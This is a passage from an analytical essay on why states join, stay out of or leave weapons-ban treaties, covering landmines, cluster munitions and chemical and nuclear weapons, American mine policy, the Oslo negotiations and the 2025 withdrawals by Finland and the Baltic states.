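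Some of the other 18 states have mines. Egypt, Israel and Syria almost certainly have stocks, and Morocco has mined the sand wall it built across Western Sahara. Votes on the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty are a rough guide to which of the 18 object to a ban. In 2024 Egypt, Israel, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Uzbekistan abstained. A vote in favour is weak evidence of support, since Estonia cast one and gave notice the following year that it was leaving the treaty. Leaving out these seven, 11 states have no obvious objection, though a few of them, including Morocco and Azerbaijan, have a recent military use for mines. I estimate from these lists that between five and ten of the landmine hold-outs do not depend on mines.

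Of the states outside the nuclear and chemical treaties, only South Sudan shows no sign of wanting either weapon. It became independent in 2011 and was in civil war two years later, so its officials had more urgent work. It does belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but by succession, meaning it took over Sudan's membership. Laos belongs to the cluster munitions treaty and hosted its 2026 review, but it has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2024 it promised to file a voluntary report under the mine ban, its first since 2011. The ten-year deadline for clearing mines may worry a country that already has so much unexploded ordnance to remove.

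Mathy's figures showed that most of the states outside the nuclear ban do not rely on nuclear weapons. "Hold-out" is a poor term for them, because most of the world's states have not ratified the ban. The states outside a treaty mostly want the weapon when nearly every other state has joined, but when membership is lower, many of them may have had other priorities.

### Great powers, rivals and linked refusals

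The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They belong to the chemical weapons treaty, which they helped negotiate, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets them keep their nuclear weapons.

Of the five treaties, India and Pakistan have joined only the chemical one. North Korea is outside all five, while South Korea belongs to the chemical and non-proliferation treaties. In both pairs, each state can cite a hostile neighbour that still has mines.

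Governments explain their refusals in similar terms. In 2024 Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the General Assembly that they supported the mine ban's humanitarian aims but that security needs kept them from joining, ICBL-CMC reports. Egypt and Iran also objected that governments had negotiated the treaty outside the United Nations. Singapore voted for the Assembly's resolution on the treaty but opposed a blanket ban, citing a sovereign right to acquire arms for self-defence.

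Egypt says it will not join the chemical weapons treaty until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed the chemical treaty in 1993 but has never ratified it, citing the threat from its neighbours. Egypt's position makes more sense given that it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 while Israel stayed out and gave nothing in return. Staying outside the chemical treaty gives Egypt something to bargain with, though probably not enough, because Israel would have to give up the weapon it regards as its last defence in exchange for Egypt giving up one it may hardly need. Linking treaties in this way also gives a government a respectable reason to keep a weapon it wants anyway.

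### Would a rival's decision change anything?

Some states would join a ban if their rival did, and others would stay out regardless. In the table, each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is for a state that would join if its rival did, and the second is for one that would not.

| | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **State joins** | 4 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
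| **State stays out** | 3 / 4 | 2 / 2 |

Both kinds of state do worst by disarming alone, so both stay out of the treaty as long as their rival does. Their choices differ only if the rival joins, because the first kind would rather neither side had the weapon, while the second would rather be the only one to have it. So while the rival is also outside the treaty, observers can't tell from a state's refusal which kind it is.

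Even two states of the first kind can both end up staying out. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and *p* is the chance that the rival joins and complies, then joining is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Staying out is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Joining is better only if *p* is above one half. If disarming alone would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, *p* must be above five-sixths. Greece and Turkey avoided this problem by filing their papers for the mine ban on the same day.

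The best evidence of whether a state would stay out of a treaty regardless of others is what it does after its rivals or neighbours join. Malaysia and Indonesia both belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but Singapore, which lies between them, does not. Myanmar has also stayed out, although Bangladesh and Thailand are members. Its army uses mines mainly against domestic opponents, so it has little reason to care whether its neighbours join. Singapore and Myanmar both look like states that would stay out regardless. Israel did not ratify the chemical weapons treaty after Syria joined in 2013, but this was only a partial test because Syria went on using chemical weapons and Egypt remained outside. Israel's preference is therefore still unclear.

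A government's offers are also evidence of whether it wants a mutual ban. If it does, it can propose that both sides join on the same day, and it loses little if the rival refuses. A government that objects on grounds of sovereignty would have the same objection whatever its rival did.

Whether a state would join a ban if its rival did also depends on what the weapon is for. One reason to keep poison gas is to deter an enemy from using it, and that reason weakens if the enemy gives it up. States keep mines to stop soldiers, so a rival's army is still a reason to keep them after the rival gives up its own. If North Korea joined the mine ban, South Korea would still face the North's army. If Pakistan joined, India would still have a disputed border with China. Most of the militarily serious states outside the mine ban would therefore probably stay out even if their rivals joined.

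### The case for and against a ban without the great powers

In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, published by the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, Groves and Bromund (2010) argue that such a ban is worse than useless because it asks responsible states to reduce their own security in the hope of persuading irresponsible ones to follow. In their view, the states that comply are those that would have used mines carefully, while the states that endanger civilians keep using them.

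They support this with studies of how much mines help in battle. In one computer simulation, an isolated American platoon was attacked by a force about seven times its size. With a minefield in front of the platoon, the attackers lost 94 per cent of their force and never took the position. Without one, they lost 25 per cent and took it every time. This is good evidence that mines can help a small force, but the simulation compared mines with no mines, and a government deciding whether to join the treaty needs to compare them with the best substitute.

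Adam Bower argues instead in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what governments expect of one another even if the strongest states reject it, and that these expectations also affect states that haven't joined. Richard Price described an earlier stage of the process in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), which gives campaigners much the same role as Petrova does. On this view, a non-member that avoids using mines, or describes each use as an exception, is responding to the ban.

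Both sides can explain why a non-member with no use for mines lays none. A better test is whether a non-member gives up a weapon it values and sticks to that decision when it needs the weapon.

### American landmine policy

The United States is the best-documented case. It supported a ban in principle in 1996 but did not sign the treaty the following year, after other governments rejected the exceptions it wanted. Since then, American policy has distinguished between persistent anti-personnel mines, which stay live indefinitely, and non-persistent ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

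| Policy | Where forces may use persistent mines | Where forces may use non-persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Korea | Anywhere |
| Bush, 2004 | Korea until 2010, then nowhere | Anywhere |
| Obama, 2014 | Nowhere | Korea |
| Trump, 2020 | Nowhere | Anywhere, with a senior commander's approval |
| Biden, 2022 | Nowhere | Korea |
| Trump, 2025 | Nowhere | Anywhere, with a senior commander's approval |

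The restriction on persistent mines has lasted through every change of president since 2004, while the one on non-persistent mines has changed with the party in power. This fits the earlier finding about substitutes, because a mine that destroys itself serves most of the same military purposes as a persistent one.

The American record before 2024 appears to support Bower's argument. American aircraft dropped about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, including anti-vehicle types. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, reports that US forces had since used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan, and that the country had neither made nor transferred any since 1997.

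The treaty explains only part of American restraint on mines. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and restricted persistent ones in 1996, before the treaty existed. It also belongs to the milder 1996 protocol on mines, which limits persistent types. After 1991 it mostly fought insurgents and weak armies, so it had little need to lay minefields.

The wording of the Obama and Biden landmine policies is stronger evidence that the ban influenced the United States. Both administrations compared American practice with a treaty the country had refused to join, and both said they were looking for alternatives to mines that would eventually let it join. A government indifferent to the ban would have had no reason to set that goal.

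Korea remained the obstacle to American membership. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that it should not be, because the mines in the demilitarised zone now belong to South Korea. An American official replied in 2022 that ownership did not matter, since the treaty also forbids members to assist anyone in using mines. Several American allies have said that joint operations with a non-member do not count as assistance. That argument is less helpful in Korea, where an American general would command the combined forces in a war and so would direct a defence built partly around minefields.

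The norm against anti-personnel mines came under pressure in November 2024, when President Biden approved sending them to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed things that could slow the Russian advance, Mutalov (2024) reports in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. Washington called the transfer a "limited exception", according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and Bower could reasonably say that even this wording acknowledges the norm. But the exception let Ukraine, a member of the treaty, obtain weapons it had promised never to acquire.

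A memorandum from the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, went further in December 2025. It cancelled Biden's policy, removed all geographic limits and ordered the armed forces to stop destroying usable mines. Its main argument was that mines help an outnumbered force hold off a larger one. But it kept the ban on persistent mines and required every mine to destroy itself within 30 days, which is stricter in some respects than the 1996 protocol. Concern for civilians therefore still affected which mines the armed forces could use.

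In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs from near Shiraz appeared to show American Gator mines. Gator dispensers can scatter both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. According to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026), specialists identified anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban, and saw no anti-personnel mines, though one cautioned that these might not have been found yet. The evidence therefore does not establish that the United States used the banned type.

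The American case supports a limited version of Bower's argument. The ban, or the campaign behind it, probably made the United States more restrained when it had little need for mines. The Trump administration could drop that restraint in 2025, as in 2020, without breaking a treaty.

### Members and non-members in 2026

*Landmine Monitor 2026* allows a rougher test across all states. Human Rights Watch, which contributed to it, reports that 157 of the treaty's 162 members say they have no stocks of anti-personnel mines. Fifteen states outside the treaty make mines or keep the option of doing so, up from 12 a year earlier. India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them.

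Four non-members used mines during the period the report covers: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. The report lists the United States only as a possible user. Among members, Ukraine used mines in breach of the treaty. Thailand has accused Cambodia of the same, but Cambodia denies it. That makes 4 confirmed users among 35 non-members and 1 among 162 members.

The gap is large, but because of the selection problem it cannot show how much the treaty restrains its members. Even outside the treaty there are few users, and Israel is not one of them, although it was at war for much of this period. Some non-members may be holding back because of the stigma, and others may have had no reason to lay mines.

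Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a rise of 10 per cent according to The National (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, so two non-members, neither of them a great power, accounted for half the total. In Myanmar, both the army and the groups fighting it lay mines, and almost two-thirds of townships are now contaminated to some extent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of Syria's victims were civilians returning home after the Assad government fell. American membership would not have prevented most of this harm. It might have put more pressure on others to join, but Myanmar's generals have ignored much heavier pressure.

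The figures partly support Groves and Bromund's complaint that the ban misses the worst offenders, but not the stronger claim that it binds only states that pose no problem. Many members once made or held mines, and the five that left clearly thought the treaty was stopping them from doing something useful.

### Lebanon

Lebanon joined the treaty even though it was at war and Israel, the neighbour it was most worried about, stayed out. Threat alone therefore doesn't decide who joins. Both kinds of state in the payoff table would have refused under those conditions, so Lebanon must have valued joining without Israel more than keeping the right to use mines.

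Lebanon most likely accepted the mine ban because it gave up little by doing so. It says it has never produced or exported mines. It could still have a stock of imported ones, but there is no public sign that its army's plans depended on them. Hezbollah, the Shia armed movement, had done most of the fighting against Israel, and Israel relied heavily on air power, which mines cannot stop. New minefields in the south would also have endangered Lebanese farmers. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), mines still contaminated at least 15.79 square kilometres of the country at the end of 2024, and UN peacekeepers estimated in 2023 that mines and cluster munitions affected at least 200,000 people.

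This explanation does not easily account for the delay, because if mines were worth so little to Lebanon, it could have joined twenty years earlier. It joined the cluster munitions treaty long before the mine ban, although Israel was outside that treaty too. Perhaps some officers wanted to keep the option of laying mines, or the government hoped to get something from Israel in return. Domestic politics may explain the timing better. A new president and prime minister took office in early 2025 and promised to bring all weapons under state control. The mine ban suits that aim because it also obliges the government to act against mines laid by armed groups.

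Lebanon is therefore strong evidence that danger alone does not keep states out, but only weak evidence that a state will give up a weapon it needs in wartime. Its first report under the treaty, due by the end of April 2027, must declare any stocks. A large and recent stock would make Lebanon a real exception to the pattern that states stay out when they depend on the weapon, while a few old mines would make its case closer to that of Albania, which had forgotten about its chemical agent.

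## Exemptions, payments and threats that bring dependent states in

States that rely heavily on a weapon often ask for easier terms before they join a ban on it. Negotiators can grant an exemption, meaning a definition, exception or delay that lets a member keep part of what it relies on. Other governments can pay a state to disarm or threaten it if it refuses.

### Terms that let a member keep something

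The cluster munitions treaty defines the banned weapon broadly, regardless of a munition's age or reliability, Riordan explains in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal introduction to the treaty for the United Nations. Some governments had wanted to permit any model with a failure rate below one per cent. Their opponents replied that bomblets that work on a test range often fail in battle, where they land in soft soil or catch in foliage.

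Instead, the negotiators exempted a narrow class of weapons based on their design. Article 2 excludes a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Britain's helicopter rocket had only nine submunitions, but they were far too light to qualify.

Germany had pressed for the exemption. Its SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that descend by parachute and use sensors to search for a vehicle. Germany signed the treaty in 2008 and had destroyed its older cluster munitions by the end of 2015. The exemption let it keep the SMArt 155, a useful weapon, and it later supplied some to Ukraine for use against Russian armour. This did little to undermine the treaty's purpose, since a shell with two self-destructing submunitions leaves few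 hazards for farmers.

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions accommodates states that rely on an ally's weapons. It lets a member's forces join operations with a non-member that might use cluster munitions. The member's forces may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request them when they alone control the choice of munition. Riordan describes the article as a compromise for states that rely on other countries' aircraft and artillery, because troops who need rescuing can seldom dictate what their rescuers fire. In return, members must try to discourage their allies from using cluster munitions. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, governments had to claim similar freedom by filing statements of how they understood the treaty.

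Canada, whose officers often serve alongside American forces, wanted this protection and ratified the treaty in 2015. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) copies the exemption for sensor-fused weapons almost word for word. The Act also lets a Canadian commander in a joint operation authorise activities in which an ally may use cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiators, resigned in protest at the government's plans for the law. Article 21 is worded so loosely that each member largely decides for itself how much help it may give.

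A long deadline delays the losses a ban imposes but doesn't reduce them. The first draft of the mine ban gave members one year to destroy their stocks. The limit rose to three years in the second draft and to four at the final conference, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended for the Red Cross. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that Chile, Spain and Finland had asked for much longer. Chile and Spain joined anyway and destroyed their stocks well before their deadlines, so they had probably asked for more time than they needed. Finland did not join until 2012.

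Britain wanted an exception for minefields in the Falkland Islands, where the plastic mines were hard to detect and few people lived nearby. The negotiators refused, but they let any member apply for more time to clear its land. Britain finished clearing the islands in 2020, eleven years after its original deadline.

The chemical weapons treaty gave its members until 2007 to destroy their arsenals, with extensions possible until 2012. This mattered to Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes of agent and little money to destroy it. Russia ratified in November 1997 and received foreign help with the work, but still finished five years after the final deadline. The other members tolerated the delay, and Russia eventually destroyed everything it had declared.

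Reservations weakened the 1925 Geneva Protocol much more. Its members accepted a ban on using gas and agreed "to be bound as between themselves". France ratified in 1926 with a reservation that the ban would bind it only towards other members and would lapse against any enemy that broke it. Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states made similar reservations, so the protocol became in effect a promise not to use gas first. Governments could still keep gas for retaliation, and several built up large stocks. The reservations probably brought in states that would otherwise have refused. The United States held out until 1975 and then joined with a reservation of its own.

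The cluster munitions treaty forbids reservations, as the mine ban does. Maslen and Herby report that at the final mine ban conference, several states tried to delete the article forbidding reservations or to add an exception for periods of armed conflict, but the text did not change.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

The United States joined the mine negotiations as a full participant only for that last conference, in Oslo in September 1997. It had no veto there, because a two-thirds majority could settle any point on which states failed to agree. Only states that had already endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote. Ninety states were full participants. About a third of them were African, and Velin writes that there were enough African states to deny the American proposals a majority. The chairman, South Africa's Jacob Selebi, never had to call a vote.

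American negotiators changed their proposals during the conference, but they had four main demands.

| Demand | What it would have allowed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| An exception for Korea | Continued use of anti-personnel mines there | Any exception would undermine a total ban |
| A changed definition | Anti-tank systems that also scatter anti-personnel mines | It would relabel a banned weapon as a legal one |
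| A nine-year delay | Time to develop substitutes | Mine-affected states wanted an early ban |
| An easier exit | Withdrawal by a member under attack | Compliance matters most in wartime |

A fifth American demand was the right to join with reservations, according to an article from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Holly Burkhalter, who wrote the article and coordinated the American campaign for a ban, says the United States presented its demands as a single package and insisted on all of them.

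The proposed exception covered activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice. It did not name Korea, but the description fits only Korea. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), President Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Koreans. He argued that the mines there endangered no civilians because nobody lived in the demilitarised zone.

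The treaty permits an anti-tank mine to have an anti-handling device, which explodes if someone tampers with the mine, provided the device is attached to the mine, linked to it or placed under it. The United States wanted to change this definition by adding "or near", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. This would have legalized three American systems that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from clearing a path. One negotiator told Velin that the change was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

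Clinton complained, with some justification, that the treaty protected other countries' anti-tank weapons and banned American ones. Several European armies used anti-handling devices, which the text allowed. The American mines were also non-persistent, and Groves and Bromund cite Pentagon tests of about 67,000 mines in which 99.99 per cent destroyed themselves as designed. But an anti-personnel mine can still kill a child before it destroys itself. Test results can also be misleading, as Britain later learned from the bomblets in Lebanon.

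A decade later, negotiators accepted an exemption of this kind for sensor-fused weapons. Those weapons detect vehicles, whereas the American mines would still have exploded when a person came near, which the mine ban was meant to prevent. Politics probably mattered too, since the states with mined land had little reason to accept a treaty that banned the cheap mines poor armies used but exempted expensive American ones.

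The two sides came closest to agreement on the delay. American negotiators eventually dropped the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year deferral of certain provisions. The Independent reported that the period would run from signature, be optional for each state and cover the laying of new mines. The Spokesman-Review reported that it would run from ratification and could have delayed full compliance by 19 years when added to the treaty's ten-year phase-out. Clinton's target of 2006 for replacing the mines in Korea fits The Independent's version better. The other negotiators considered a general transition period, which The Independent put at two years, but the United States thought the offer insufficient.

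An easier exit would have let a state leave just when it wanted to use mines. Under the final text, a member at war stays bound by its obligations until the war ends. The United States was not the only state that wanted more freedom in an emergency. Velin reports that Venezuela had sought the right to use mines when its security and territory were in serious danger.

The other governments also doubted that concessions would achieve much. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any unambiguous ban in the near future, so weakening the text for the United States would not persuade those two to join. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the states that favoured a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. The conference adopted the text on 18 September, the day after Clinton announced that he would not sign.

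### What the ban gained and lost by refusing

The refusal gave the treaty a simple rule that applied to every member. This made breaches easier to recognise, and other states with tense borders had no precedent for seeking their own exception. More than 120 governments signed the treaty within two days in December 1997.

Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), argues in a foreword for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019) that the treaty also changed the behaviour of major powers outside it. In support, ICBL (2016) reports that Russia said in 2010 it had destroyed 10 million mines, and that China said in 2014 it had 5 million, compared with an earlier estimate of 110 million. The Chinese comparison is weak evidence because the earlier figure was an outside estimate, not an official count, and may have been far too high. Armies also discard old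 mines for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

Because the United States did not join, the treaty placed no legal limits on American policy. Even with an exception for Korea, membership would have barred the United States from sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025, the Trump administration would have had to withdraw from the treaty before it could allow the use of these mines worldwide.

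It is less clear whether the United States would have stayed a member after the nine years. In 1998 the Clinton administration promised to sign by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable substitutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*. The United States did not sign by then. The Institute for Policy Studies had pointed out that the promise let the Pentagon keep its mines for as long as it failed to replace them. A binding deadline would have given the Pentagon a stronger reason to hurry, but it might equally have led the Senate to reject the treaty or a later president to leave it. The deferral might have been worth granting if the United States had given up its other demands, but it would not have guaranteed American membership.

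### Ukraine, Libya and Syria

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to take control of the weapons and maintain them. Its armed forces therefore did not depend on the warheads at the time, though some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep them as insurance against Russia.

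In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for the disarmament. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December. The United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum the same day, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, though none of them promised to defend it.

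The exchange of warheads for fuel worked well because each side could deliver in instalments and stop if the other did. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, and once the last warheads left in 1996, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and attempted to conquer the rest of the country in 2022. This does not prove that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, because trying to keep them might have led to sanctions, isolation or a Russian attack in the 1990s, before Ukraine had a weapon it could use.

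Libya had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975 but was secretly violating it. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it joined the chemical weapons treaty weeks later. Years of sanctions had damaged the economy, American forces had invaded Iraq that spring, and a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya had been caught in October. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered, since secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun before the invasion.

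Libya depended little on what it gave up. Its nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb, and it declared only about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and later restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Western governments had not promised to protect him from a revolt, but North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya that year as a warning against disarming. Libya had not fully kept its side of the deal, since Gaddafi never declared some chemical shells that the government that replaced him later found.

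Syria came closer to depending on its chemical weapons. It had built them largely to deter Israel, and its army was also using gas in the civil war. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, less than four weeks after the attack.

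By June 2014, foreign ships had removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, a considerable achievement in the middle of a war. But Syria had not declared everything, and international investigators later held its government responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin in 2017. The threat of force had been strong enough to make Syria sign and hand over a large arsenal. It weakened once the crisis had passed, although the United States did strike Syria in 2017 and 2018 after new chemical attacks.

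None of the three states gave up a weapon that its defence clearly depended on. Ukraine could not fire its warheads, Libya had no bomb, and Syria kept some of its gas and the conventional weapons it used for most of its killing. The cases suggest that payment and threats can bring a reluctant state into a treaty if its dependence on the weapon is limited. After these cases, the next state is likely to demand more before it disarms, because it will have to rely on promises that others can break years later.

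### Who may block a treaty

Negotiators also decide how many states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, and whether particular states must be among them. At Oslo, some governments thought 40 ratifications too many for the mine ban, and the Red Cross pointed out that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two. Maslen and Herby write that other governments wanted more than 40 because giving up mines had serious consequences for their security. The cluster munitions treaty needed 30. When the rule sets a number without naming particular states, no single state can stop the others from going ahead.

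The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. All of them took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but any one of these nine can keep it from taking effect.

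The rule makes sense for states that would accept a ban only if their rivals did, because they can ratify without fear of being bound alone. Russia, China and Britain wanted India and other states with nuclear ambitions on the list, so that the treaty would not restrict the established powers while leaving newcomers free to test. India had already rejected the treaty's terms, and it objected strongly to a rule that put it under pressure to join.

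Requiring so many states to ratify makes failure likely even when each is fairly willing. If each of the 44 independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 10 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds could be better or worse, but a few states determined not to ratify are enough to reduce them to zero.

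The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a middle course on ratification. Before it could take effect, it had to be ratified by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which all wanted the treaty, and by 40 other states. It didn't need ratification by China and France, which joined in 1992.

The test ban has had some influence even without legal force. North Korea is the only state to have announced a nuclear test since 1998, and an international network of monitoring stations is operating. But members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, a serious limitation if they suspect a small underground test.

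### Strict terms and wide membership

Each additional duty gives some state a reason to stay out of a treaty, so stricter terms should mean fewer members. What happened after the Oslo conference only partly supports this. Velin listed Australia, Japan, Kuwait, Spain and Venezuela as full participants whose signature was in doubt. Several had supported looser terms. Four of the five signed in December 1997 and Kuwait joined ten years later, all without the concessions they had wanted.

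States with a stronger need for mines were harder to persuade. In 1997 the Arms Control Association named 17 states that seemed unlikely to sign the Mine Ban Treaty. Greece, Turkey, Iraq, Sri Lanka and the former Yugoslavia have since joined without any change to its terms, in some cases after a war ended or a rival agreed to join. The other 12 have still not joined, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas.

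The milder 1996 protocol on mines lets armies keep anti-personnel mines but requires them to be detectable. At least 90 per cent of those scattered from aircraft or by artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Seven of the 12 states outside the ban have accepted these rules: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea. Yet according to Groves and Bromund, the protocol had only 94 members in 2010, far fewer than the ban.

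Milder terms therefore attracted fewer states overall but more of those with large armies and a use for mines. Many states without mines may have seen little point in joining a protocol that only regulated the weapon's use, whereas joining a ban gave them a cause to support and a claim to assistance with mine clearance. Stricter terms did discourage dependent states from joining, although the total number of members doesn't show this.

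Concessions seem to work best when they cover a small part of what a ban forbids. Germany kept one type of shell and gave up the rest. But the United States already planned to destroy its persistent mines outside Korea, so its demands at Oslo would have protected much of what it still wanted to keep. Accepting those demands to bring it in would have produced a treaty close to existing American policy, with a deadline that a later government might not have honoured. The ban's supporters also had less reason to accept them because the 1996 protocol already existed, and the United States ratified it in 1999.

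## Why members leave when they need the weapon again

The negotiators at Oslo let members leave the mine ban, but refused to let them do so in the middle of a war. Each of the six main treaties has a withdrawal clause, which specifies how and how soon a member may leave. If a treaty has no such clause, the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow a state to leave only if the other members agree or if the treaty's history or nature shows that members may.

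| Treaty | Notice | If the leaving state is at war when the notice runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | No special rule |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | No special rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months | Bound until the war ends |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 months | Bound until the war ends |
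| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Bound until the war ends |

A state leaving one of the first three treaties, or the nuclear ban, must declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The mine and cluster munitions treaties require a full explanation of the reasons for leaving. Nobody has to approve the explanation, so the notice period and the rule about war are the actual constraints on a government.

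### What a right to leave is worth

Suppose a government expects ten calm years followed by ten dangerous ones. Membership is worth 1 a year to it in the calm years and −4 a year in the dangerous ones, when its army wants the weapon back. If it could never leave, joining would be worth 10 − 40, or −30. If it could leave and rebuild its stock within two years of the danger appearing, joining would be worth 10 − 8, or 2. If that took three years, joining would be worth −2, and the government should stay out.

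The right to withdraw makes joining a treaty safer for a state that may need the weapon again. It also weakens the promise to give up the weapon, since other members can rely on that promise for little longer than the notice period.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes how a withdrawal clause in an environmental treaty insures a state in case other members leave or circumstances change. A long notice period also protects the state, because its partners cannot leave suddenly to take advantage of the remaining members, a point the paper draws from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). On this reasoning, notice should be longest where a member would gain most by leaving while the others kept their promises.

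A notice period can also outlast the government that gives notice. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change (Huikuri 2023). The agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Donald Trump lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under his successor after only 107 days.

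The six-month notice period is too short for that to happen often. It also did little to protect the mine ban's members from a surprise, because Russia, the neighbour the leavers feared, had never joined and was not relying on their promises. The rule that keeps members in the ban during a war probably mattered more, because it means a government that thinks it may need mines has to leave while it is still at peace.

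### Finland

Finland's land border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, and its small standing army would depend on reservists in a war. Minefields could delay an attacker in the forests while the reservists assembled. Finland therefore stayed out of the mine ban treaty in 1997. Its governments first aimed to join by 2006, then moved the date to 2012 to give the army time to replace its mines.

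By 2011 Finland and Poland were the only European Union members outside the treaty, which was awkward for Finland because it usually supported disarmament. Finland acceded in January 2012 and had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. The government had promised at least €200 million for substitutes. Some of the money paid for small surveillance drones, and the army also acquired charges that a soldier sets off by hand, which the treaty allows. Finland had mines and a use for them, but it joined once its government thought it could manage with substitutes.

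Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed that judgement. Finland gained powerful allies when it joined NATO in April 2023, but its interest in mines still grew. In November 2024 the head of the armed forces, General Janne Jaakkola, called for a debate about leaving the mine ban, pointing to Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. The government announced on 1 April 2025 that Finland would leave, and parliament approved the decision by a large majority in June.

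Finland's formal explanation, which the depositary circulated in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), is that the country must be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare". This may explain why the substitutes no longer seemed enough. For a few weeks, guided weapons and drones can do much of what a minefield does, but an army can use them up faster than factories replace them. If that was the reasoning, Finland had bought substitutes for a shorter war than the one it came to fear. The notice doesn't go into this detail or mention the earlier purchases.

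Finland's exit from the Ottawa Convention took effect on 10 January 2026. Officials could start planning to bring mines back only then, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*.

### Lithuania, then the other four

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the government gave notice in September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. SIPRI calls this the first withdrawal from a humanitarian arms-control treaty. Lithuania had held no cluster munitions before or during its membership, so it was seeking a new option rather than recovering a weapon it had given up.

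The day after Lithuania's exit, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should leave the mine ban. He was also considering withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty, although Poland had never joined it, according to Liang (2025) in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. The Finnish government decided two weeks later, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*.

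| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Plans for mines, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
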